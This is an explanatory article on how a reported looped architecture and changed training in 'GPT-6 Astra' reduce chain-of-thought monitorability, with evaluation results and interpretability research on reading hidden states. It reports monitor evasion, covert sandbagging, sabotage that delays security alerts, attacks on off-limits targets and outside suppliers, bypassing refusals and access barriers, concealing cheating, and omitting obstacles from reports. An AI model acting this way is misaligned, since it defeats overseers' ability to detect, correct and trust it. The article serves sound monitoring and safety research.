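OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and called it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. If press reports are right, Astra brings recurrent depth to a frontier system from research models of up to 54 billion parameters. Astra can do far more without written reasoning than OpenAI's earlier models, and its chain of thought is less informative to monitors. One would expect both changes if recurrent depth had moved some reasoning into hidden states. OpenAI attributes them mostly to greater general capability. The two explanations are hard to separate because OpenAI changed Astra's training as well as its architecture.

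### What OpenAI has confirmed

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance, but that Astra and models like it would reveal less of their thinking. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared the technique to the one in Huginn, the looped model from Geiping and colleagues, and said OpenAI was limiting the technique's use to keep the chain of thought legible.

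OpenAI has confirmed less than this. A few hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on X that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that CoT monitoring was getting weaker, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, reported that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later. Three months on, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

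"Within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth means anywhere from half to double. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100, another current OpenAI model could have 50 and Astra 200, which is four times as much. To explain a drop in monitorability since GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, we would need to compare Astra's depth with Sol's, but Pachocki compared it only with GPT-4's. We also can't tell from the statement whether Astra's loops share an attention cache, which could let hidden computation continue from one token to the next.

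Arike guesses that Astra's loop count is three or four, assuming that a single pass is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but at least half as deep. Four passes through a stack half as deep as GPT-4, or three through a stack two-thirds as deep, would equal twice GPT-4's depth. If only some of the layers loop, as in Huginn, Astra could run them more often without exceeding that total depth.

The reports describe Astra as having one block of layers that runs several times, with no fast and slow modules like those in HRM. Nothing public shows that Astra is hierarchical, so it is evidence about looping but provides little evidence about whether hierarchical designs work in frontier models.

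A looped transformer can still produce a long chain of thought, because the loops run before each token and the model then writes that token and continues. Some coverage also got this wrong, including Kahn's, which said that the model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Astra does produce a long chain of thought, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, read it in raw form and could generally understand it. However, Astra's writing was more compressed than that of earlier OpenAI models and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task.

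### How OpenAI tests monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, has a long chapter on monitorability. In its main set of tests, Astra performs a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. OpenAI then compares that answer with the known truth. It runs the monitor in three ways:

- A CoT-only monitor sees the inputs and the chain of thought.
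- An action-only monitor sees the inputs, the outputs, and the tool calls with their results.
- A full-context monitor sees all of this, as OpenAI's monitors do in real use.

Some tests introduce a change, such as a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it affected Astra's answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps Astra took. In a third group, the monitor has to judge a property of the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task.

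The score has to penalise false alarms as well as missed cases, because a monitor that flags everything would otherwise look perfect. OpenAI uses a measure called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches (TPR) by the share of innocent cases that it clears (TNR):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

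### Results without instructions to avoid monitoring

When OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion, the CoT-only and full-context monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. The action-only monitor did better on Astra.

Most of the decline in the CoT-only score came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared only long chains of similar length, the score gap largely closed on several tests, including one in which the model carries out a hidden side task.

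The gap remained even in long chains on two tests, one measuring how a patient's stated opinion affected answers to health questions and the other concerning destructive actions. The evaluators' changes shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought looked complete while leaving out what mattered, and the reasons it gave appeared unrelated to those changes. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary programming, while Sol more often stated that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

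Only some of the gain in action-only scores is a real improvement. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. On another, Astra scored higher because it was less skilled than Sol at hiding its misconduct, though it tried just as hard.

Shorter chains with gaps in them are consistent with partial displacement of chain-of-thought, but they don't show that recurrence caused it, because a better model may solve a problem in fewer steps with or without loops. OpenAI says that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and also tends to do so less.

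### Results when Astra had reason to hide

A model could also make its chain of thought (CoT) misleading on purpose. To find out how well Astra could do this, OpenAI first measured CoT controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark question with an instruction such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. High scores are bad for oversight because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead a monitor.

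On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In AISI's own test, the rates were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Scores depend heavily on chain length because control weakens as reasoning gets longer.

In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question needed only recall, which Astra can do within a forward pass, so the written text could be about anything. This would not work for a problem that Astra can solve only by writing down its steps.

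Six months earlier, controllability had seemed a minor concern. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains at 10,000 characters. The underlying study also found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning.

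OpenAI then tested evasion directly. In one experiment, it instructed Astra to attack an off-limits target, because Astra seldom did so unprompted. The CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack when Astra didn't know it was being monitored. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Detection fell further when OpenAI explicitly told Astra to evade the monitor. The full-context monitor still caught every attack.

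Other tests asked Astra to complete a hidden act of sabotage during ordinary programming work:

- In a copy of OpenAI's own systems, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past a CoT-only monitor. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor that saw the whole record. It had some success in keeping OpenAI's production system from giving the incident top priority, which would have alerted the security team.
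- In a test of escaping from restricted environments, with 40 coding tasks and 10 environments, Astra often evaded the CoT-only monitor at low reasoning effort. At higher effort it was more likely to mention the forbidden task in its reasoning. It never evaded the full-context monitor.

These results suggest that monitors can still catch misconduct when the chain of thought is less informative, if the misconduct leaves a visible trace in the model's actions. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, leaves almost no trace, because a deliberate error looks much like an honest mistake. When OpenAI asked Astra to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also asked the models to avoid detection, a CoT-only monitor built to find sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared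 with nearly all of Sol's. On a programming benchmark, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which sees the full record, detected almost no sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Astra was much less successful when the hidden task needed written reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems while programming, choosing problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a full-context monitor always detected the hidden work. OpenAI infers that Astra can't conceal essential reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought.

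That inference is reasonable for mathematics, though the monitor knew to look for irrelevant calculations. It may not hold for planning sabotage, because a model could write mostly harmless-looking notes about how a system operates and leave only the decision to misuse them unwritten. Models can also do a growing set of tasks without writing out their reasoning.

OpenAI told Astra to misbehave in all the tests in this group, so they measure what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do.

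### Better behaviour and less visible reasoning

Astra is better aligned than Sol on most of OpenAI's measures of how the models tend to behave. The table gives the share of cases in which each model misbehaved. The first three rows come from tests at maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal from an automated reviewer | 5 | 0 |
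| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked an off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | 0.135 | 0.063 |

The last row comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. But OpenAI's monitor judged misconduct on these tasks from the chain of thought, so a model whose chain of thought reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving better. The other rows depend more on what the model did.

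In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated more often than Sol's, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8%. Astra kept its advantage when those cases were left out, but it might also notice a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found such awareness in about half of its samples at maximum effort, so it considered Astra's low rates of misconduct weak evidence about the model's alignment.

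One outside test went the other way. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra, which was supposed to be solving a contained cybersecurity exercise, completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2% of AISI's runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In one comparison, clearer instructions reduced the behaviour from 60 of 499 runs, when internet access wasn't mentioned, to 2 of 500, when it was ruled out more explicitly. AISI noted that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and that it was unclear whether this affected its actions.

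So Astra may well be safer than Sol on average even though it is harder to monitor. But the evidence for its safety comes partly from reading its chain of thought.

### What Astra can do without writing

Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, including tasks whose answer is a single number. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers this mode. Two outside groups have estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning, measured by how long a person would need to do them.

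On competition mathematics, AISI measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra, nearly nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI had limited time and warned that some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, the study by Gould, Ward and colleagues that put GPT-5.5 at about three minutes. Astra was right at least 98% of the time on ten of them. That makes a time horizon hard to estimate, because the method fits a curve to the fall in success as tasks get longer. If success hardly falls, the curve can cross 50% almost anywhere. The researchers tried several ways around this, mostly using the 31 benchmarks with short answers:

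| Method | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 short-answer benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours on which Astra scores 0% | 18.7 minutes |
| Only benchmarks on which Astra's success varies | 9.2 minutes |
| Middle value of the 16 benchmarks that give a usable horizon on their own | 2 to 3 minutes |

The imaginary benchmarks stand in for long tasks that the suite lacks. Astra would plausibly fail a two-day task if it wrote nothing down, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary. Changing their number and length moved the middle estimate between 13 minutes and 1.6 hours. The two lowest figures in the table have the opposite problem, since they leave out the benchmarks on which Astra did best. The researchers' overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. GPT-5.5's range is wider, from under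 a minute to 62 minutes.

The raw scores are firmer evidence of a jump. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2, short-answer version | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
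| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Computing a hash | 4 | 20 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra's prompt differed from GPT-5.5's and urged it to answer immediately. Astra also gave one answer per question, while GPT-5.5 gave eight. These differences are unlikely to explain gains of 50 points.

Astra also reportedly led other OpenAI models by roughly three to four times on LatentMathBench. That ratio depends on how hard the problems are. If one model solves 40% of a hard set and another solves 10%, the first has a fourfold lead, but the same two models might score 95% and 80% on an easier set.

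Even the low end of the range, eight minutes, would exceed the median forecast in *Think Fast*, which had frontier models passing seven minutes by 2028. Going from 3 minutes to 18.7 takes about 2.6 doublings, which would have taken about 2.6 years at the earlier rate of one doubling a year. On these estimates, displacement has sped up considerably, whatever the cause.

### Whether looping caused the decline

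In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that Astra's higher controllability is not specifically due to architectural changes. This denial doesn't cover the rise in no-CoT ability, where extra depth should matter most.

The narrow claim has good support. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, when a model's architecture normally stays fixed, so training must have played a part. OpenAI was also fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or punished the content of the chain of thought to any significant extent. It had done so by accident with some earlier models. Redwood Research judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out because training on final outputs alone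 can also change how a model reasons in text.

But OpenAI also found that controllability rises with no-CoT ability. A model that depends less on its written reasoning has more freedom to write something else. If looping increases what Astra can do without writing, it could make the chain of thought easier to control as a side effect, and reinforcement learning could then exploit that freedom.

OpenAI published a broader study in November. Pachocki and 14 co-authors (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. They found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, while lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.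 For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Every developer tries to lower perplexity, and models with lower perplexity are generally more capable. This link is the best evidence for OpenAI's explanation. If better prediction alone lets a model do more in each forward pass, monitorability will decline as models improve, with or without loops. draganover also found a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT ability.

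However, looping is one way to lower perplexity, so perplexity and architecture are not rival causes. In *SMELT*'s experiments, looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given prediction error by 7% to 18%. If looping affected Astra only by improving its predictions, and by a similar amount, it would account for a small part of such a large jump. It could account for more only if added depth helps hidden reasoning beyond what perplexity predicts. The November study lists architecture separately from perplexity, and draganover argues that designs such as looping can increase no-CoT ability further. Both suggest an additional effect, but neither gives its size in Astra.

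Pachocki's limit on depth does not make that effect negligible. *Think Fast* estimated from open models that adding 30% more layers doubles the no-CoT time horizon. On that rule, doubling the depth multiplies the horizon by

$$2^{\,\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

which would take GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. This happens to match the central estimate for Astra, but it is probably too generous to looping. The deeper models behind the rule differed from the shallower ones in other ways too, and repeated layers should help less than new ones. Arike makes both points. Still, a change in depth that OpenAI could fairly describe as less than a factor of two might have a large effect on what the model can do silently.

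Astra's scores are mixed evidence for greater depth. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* emphasises gains on tasks that need serial reasoning, and Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups fits greater depth well, since each lookup needs the result of the one before. Sudoku, KenKen and hashing also need many dependent steps, yet Astra improved on them by only 6 to 16 points, compared with 25 points on graduate-level science, which depends heavily on knowledge. Small recurrent models owe much of their success on Sudoku to repeated computation, but Astra's loops, if it has them, don't seem to give it a similar skill.

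Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points when the researchers added a string of 500 counting numbers to each question. This filler gives a model more positions to compute on. In an ordinary transformer, or a looped one with a separate cache for each loop, that adds parallel computation but no depth. Depth was therefore not the only limit on Astra's unwritten reasoning, at least if its loops don't share a cache.

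The public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed, but also with OpenAI's account, and nobody outside the company can compare Astra with a similar model that has no loops. Looping probably contributed to Astra's no-CoT ability, though the effect could be small or large, and training probably raised its controllability more than looping did. OpenAI could help clarify the size of looping's effect by publishing no-CoT results for matched looped and unlooped models, or for Astra at different loop counts.

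### How much depth is safe

Even if the exact depth were known, people could still disagree about what it implies. Arike finds the comparison with GPT-4 reassuring because models of that depth still need text for complex tasks, and because a 32-layer stack that runs twice is no harder to monitor than 64 separate layers. Arike also quotes an objection from Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher. Experts in circuit complexity told Irving that limiting a circuit's depth gives useful guarantees only if the limit is very low; a depth in the hundreds would be "a fake bound".

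The objection applies to ordinary models too, since many already have dozens of layers or more. It means that developers can't use a depth limit to prove a model incapable of dangerous hidden reasoning and have to measure what the model can do. Arike cites a rough estimate from Joey Yudelson that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in a sabotage benchmark. If so, evasion grows much more slowly with depth than the time horizon does. Arike doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to plan a robust deception of the monitors, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be.

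### Whether OpenAI could turn up the loops

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" for depth that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at much greater depth and get better results, perhaps after a little extra training. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

The smaller looped models suggest that whether Astra would benefit from running more loops depends on whether its training included high loop counts, as Huginn's did. Adding loops would probably achieve little or do harm if OpenAI trained Astra with a small, fixed number, but it might help if OpenAI varied the number during training. Pachocki's statement describes the models as they were in September and doesn't distinguish between these cases.

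Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's hidden reasoning was a large or above-trend jump, and the no-CoT tests have since shown that it was. The remaining question was whether the new architecture makes it natural to increase depth greatly in a later model. Public research on smaller models makes a move from three or four loops to eight more plausible than a move to hundreds. Eight loops of the same stack would make Astra two to about 2.7 times as deep as it is now, and up to five times as deep as GPT-4.

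OpenAI has already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. It performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. So the decline in monitorability has continued for at least one more release. These results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra uses more loops.

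### Cost and resistance to copying

The commercial case for looping is partly about cost. Kahn presents it as a way to save computing power, although it mainly saves stored parameters. A looped model can still be cheaper to use if it writes fewer tokens, and OpenAI markets its newest models on that saving. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra uses 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional projects, and each token costs customers 20% less. If a task's output costs $10 with GPT-6 Astra, it would cost about $6.24 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

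Shorter reasoning saves money and gives monitors less evidence, whether or not a model uses loops. Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's November study describes earlier OpenAI work in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A developer can therefore gain some monitorability by paying for more text on every request.

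Kahn suggests that looping may also make a model harder to copy, because it hides part of the reasoning. Competitors can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation, and written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows each step. American developers and the US government have accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The protection is probably modest in a model like Astra, since it still writes a chain of thought, and a company can already withhold that and show customers a summary.

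Withholding it also makes oversight harder. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, and warned that this could undermine monitoring by outsiders who rely on them.

Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. A competitor that believes OpenAI has gained an advantage from looping might use more of it, with less concern for legibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard with precise technical specifications. Other critics accused OpenAI of crossing a line the industry had drawn, but whether it did depends on what developers had actually promised.

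## Reading hidden states without a chain of thought

A developer can record every number in a model's hidden states, even if the model writes nothing, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. If overseers could do that reliably, losing the chain of thought would matter much less. Researchers have tried to interpret hidden states in HRM, which is small enough to analyze in detail, and in large language models, where new tools describe them in English.

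### How HRM reaches an answer

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu followed HRM's hidden state from segment to segment as the model solved Sudokus. They concluded that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning.

Ren and Liu first tested the assumption that HRM's state stops changing once it has reached the answer. The state does stop changing on very hard puzzles like those in the training set. But when they blanked out a single row or cell of a finished grid, HRM often reached the answer and then overwrote it. It stayed stable on such puzzles only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed in every segment to solve a puzzle with one blank cell.

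Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to its training data, which contained only very hard puzzles and so gave it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. The failures disappeared when they added partly solved copies of the training puzzles.

Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly with each segment. On a single puzzle, it usually drops a little, stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Some failed runs wander, while others settle on a wrong grid.

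To explain why a wrong grid can be stable, Ren and Liu counted its rule violations:

$$E = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\ n_{u,d} - 1)$$

Here $n_{u,d}$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$, where $u$ is a row, column or box. A legal grid scores zero. In one puzzle that Ren and Liu mapped, moving from the wrong state towards the right one slightly raised the number of violations before lowering it to zero. A process that accepted only improvements would get stuck in the wrong state. They don't claim that HRM actually minimises this score.

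If success depends on where the state starts, more attempts should help. Rerunning HRM on the same puzzle repeats the same computation, so Ren and Liu renamed the puzzle's digits in nine ways and used ten checkpoints from one training run. They took a majority vote among the attempts in which HRM halted on its own. The table shows the percentage of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved.

| Attempts | Original training | With partly solved puzzles added |
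|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2 | 79.3 |
| Renamed digits | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| Both | 85.4 | 96.9 |

On Maze-Hard, using ten checkpoints raised the score from 74.5% to 92.1%.

This evidence doesn't establish that the model is guessing. Voting also helps language models that write out their steps, so a gain from voting doesn't show that each attempt was a guess. A sudden drop in error could also follow gradual progress that the output layer doesn't reveal, much as a person may rule out options for ten minutes and then quickly fill in the grid. Under either explanation, the grid decoded while the error is level gives an overseer little warning of what the model will do next.

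### Where HRM keeps its solution

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* examines the two modules separately. Rodrigues and Kang altered each module's state while HRM was running and measured the effect on its answers. On Sudoku, where the unaltered model gets about 80% of cells right, they tried three main changes:

- **Erasing a state for one segment.** Erasing the slow state lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points in the first segment and 26 points in the last. Erasing the fast state never cost more than a point.
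- **Freezing a state.** Stopping the slow state from changing near the start of the run cost 9.1 points, and stopping it later cost less. Freezing the fast state made almost no difference.
- **Swapping in a state from another puzzle.** With another puzzle's slow state in the last segment, cell accuracy fell from 78.3% to 11.6%, about what random digits would score. HRM had switched to the other puzzle's solution, and even overwrote some of the digits it had been given. Swapping the fast state cost 0.1 points.

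On Sudoku, then, the slow state holds a draft of the solution, as Jolicoeur-Martineau had found by decoding it. The fast state also matters, since erasing it in every segment lowered the score by 19.3 points, as much as erasing the slow state in every segment. HRM can presumably rebuild the fast state after a single erasure.

On mazes, the roles largely reverse. Swapping in another maze's fast state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Swapping the slow state had little effect until the last segment, where it reduced the share by 26 points. The fast module seems to hold the route while HRM is working, and the slow module seems to matter most when HRM produces the answer.

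The slow module therefore doesn't hold a readable plan in the usual sense. On Sudoku it holds a draft answer that the output layer can display as a grid, but the grid doesn't show what HRM will try next or why it changed a digit. On mazes, the slow module alone is the wrong place for an overseer to look during most of the run. Even the Sudoku draft is easy to read only because the answer is a grid. A draft of an agent's next command would reveal much less about the agent's goal.

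### Information that HRM may not use

Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read one fact from a hidden state. Probes on the slow state in the last segment classified whether a digit repeated another in its row with 88.3% accuracy, and whether a maze solution was a valid path with 95.7% accuracy. But about 93% of HRM's maze paths were valid by then, so a probe that always output "valid" would be almost as accurate, unless the researchers balanced the test set.

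A probe can find information that the model itself ignores. Each linear probe reads the state $z$ along one direction $\hat{w}$, so Rodrigues and Kang removed that direction and let HRM continue:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z^{\top}\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Removing the direction that the probe found did no more harm than removing a random direction. Either HRM doesn't use that signal, or it has the same information elsewhere in the state. Either way, an accurate probe is weak evidence about how HRM reached its answer.

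Rodrigues and Kang then tried sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.42. They infer that HRM's computation is spread across the hidden state rather than concentrated in a small set of features.

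A simpler explanation may be that the autoencoder copies the hidden state imperfectly. Both tests replace the hidden state with this copy, and its errors could cause most of the damage. About 88% of the 2,048 features in the Sudoku dictionary fired less than 0.1% of the time, if at all. If the 50 random features came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of them did almost nothing, yet removing all 50 was as harmful as removing the most active ones. Copying errors would also explain the near-identical losses of 29.64 and 29.63 points in an HRM trained with a longer learning signal. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that this tool works badly on HRM, but not that HRM's reasoning has no separable parts.

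### Translating activations into English

Large language models have an advantage over HRM here because a copy of the model can already write. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this to build a translator for Anthropic's Claude models. It translates one activation at a time, meaning the hidden state at one layer and one position in the text.

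A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short English description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, English takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. Training has two stages:

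1. Both parts learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the text up to that point. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation, while the reconstructor learns to do this better.

The researchers measure success as the share of variation between activations that the reconstruction captures. For an activation $h$, its reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the average activation $\bar{h}$, this is

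$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in other ways:

- On five tasks with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.
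- Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so the two parts had probably not invented a private code.
- When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted the change back into a vector and added it to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time.
- An AI investigator examined a model that developers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. With an NLA, the investigator could find the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

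The rhyming test provides the kind of causal evidence that HRM's probes did not. NLAs can also detect thoughts that a model doesn't write down. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never said so. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's written reasoning. The NLA missed the suspicion even at tokens next to where the model wrote it down, so an NLA's failure to detect a thought is not good evidence that the thought is absent.

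### False claims in the descriptions

NLA explanations also contain many false claims about the text a model has read. One explanation, for a passage on Korean historical records, included the name of a source that was not in the passage. The explanations are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and claims that recur at several positions are more likely to be true.

The training objective helps explain the errors. If the reconstructor recovers the same activation with or without a false detail, training doesn't penalize the verbalizer for including it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that this problem comes from the objective itself, so making the model larger won't fix it.

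*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitor could pick the true description of an activation over a false one. The monitor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the false description came from another activation. When it was a fluent version of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, the monitor chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The monitor could tell which conversation a description came from, but often not whether a particular claim in it was true. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because "the model is fixing the bug" and "the model is hiding the bug" differ by one claim.

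Researchers disagree about whether more training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen slowed the increase in three families of open models by instead training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description.

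*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that a set of extensions reduced NLAs' false claims. Some of these extensions let an NLA draw on several layers and positions at once. The paper also reports that long training can lower scores on some auditing tests. The tools are improving quickly, but developers can't expect longer training alone to fix them.

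### DiffusionGemma's intermediate states

DiffusionGemma, the Google DeepMind model that revises a whole block of text over as many as 48 passes, needs a much simpler translator. The vector it carries between passes at each position is a weighted average of word vectors, with more weight on likelier words:

$$S = \text{softmax}(\ell/\tau)\, W_E$$

Here $\ell$ holds the model's score for each token, $\tau$ controls how much weight goes to the top-scoring tokens, and $W_E$ is the table of word vectors. The design itself keeps the vectors close to words.

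Engels and colleagues first tested whether the model needs anything beyond its most likely tokens. Its benchmark scores didn't drop when they kept only information about tokens with a probability above 3%. They then checked whether those tokens make sense to a reader. Across 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position, even in the first passes. When they instead kept the eight most likely tokens, many unrelated words remained in late passes. These words are probably noise, but the team couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

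Finally, they gave monitors the model's written reasoning and answers, and found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma 4. However, most responses ran over several blocks, and the model writes blocks one at a time, in order, much like an ordinary language model. Monitoring might work less well in a test confined to one block.

The final text can leave out a value the model used to produce it. In one example, the team asked for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it, so the digit was visible only in the intermediate passes.

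### Whether activation reading can replace the text

A repeated block may be easier to read than a stack of different layers if its intermediate states stay close to the form of the output. DiffusionGemma's states do so by design, and HybridAgent lost only a point or two when its latent thoughts were replaced with the closest words. HRM's training also pushes its states toward the form of the output, because it compares the decoded grid with the solution after every segment. But whether the states stay readable depends more on the training than on the repetition. HRM-Text gets no such correction between passes, so nothing in its training directly keeps the intermediate states readable.

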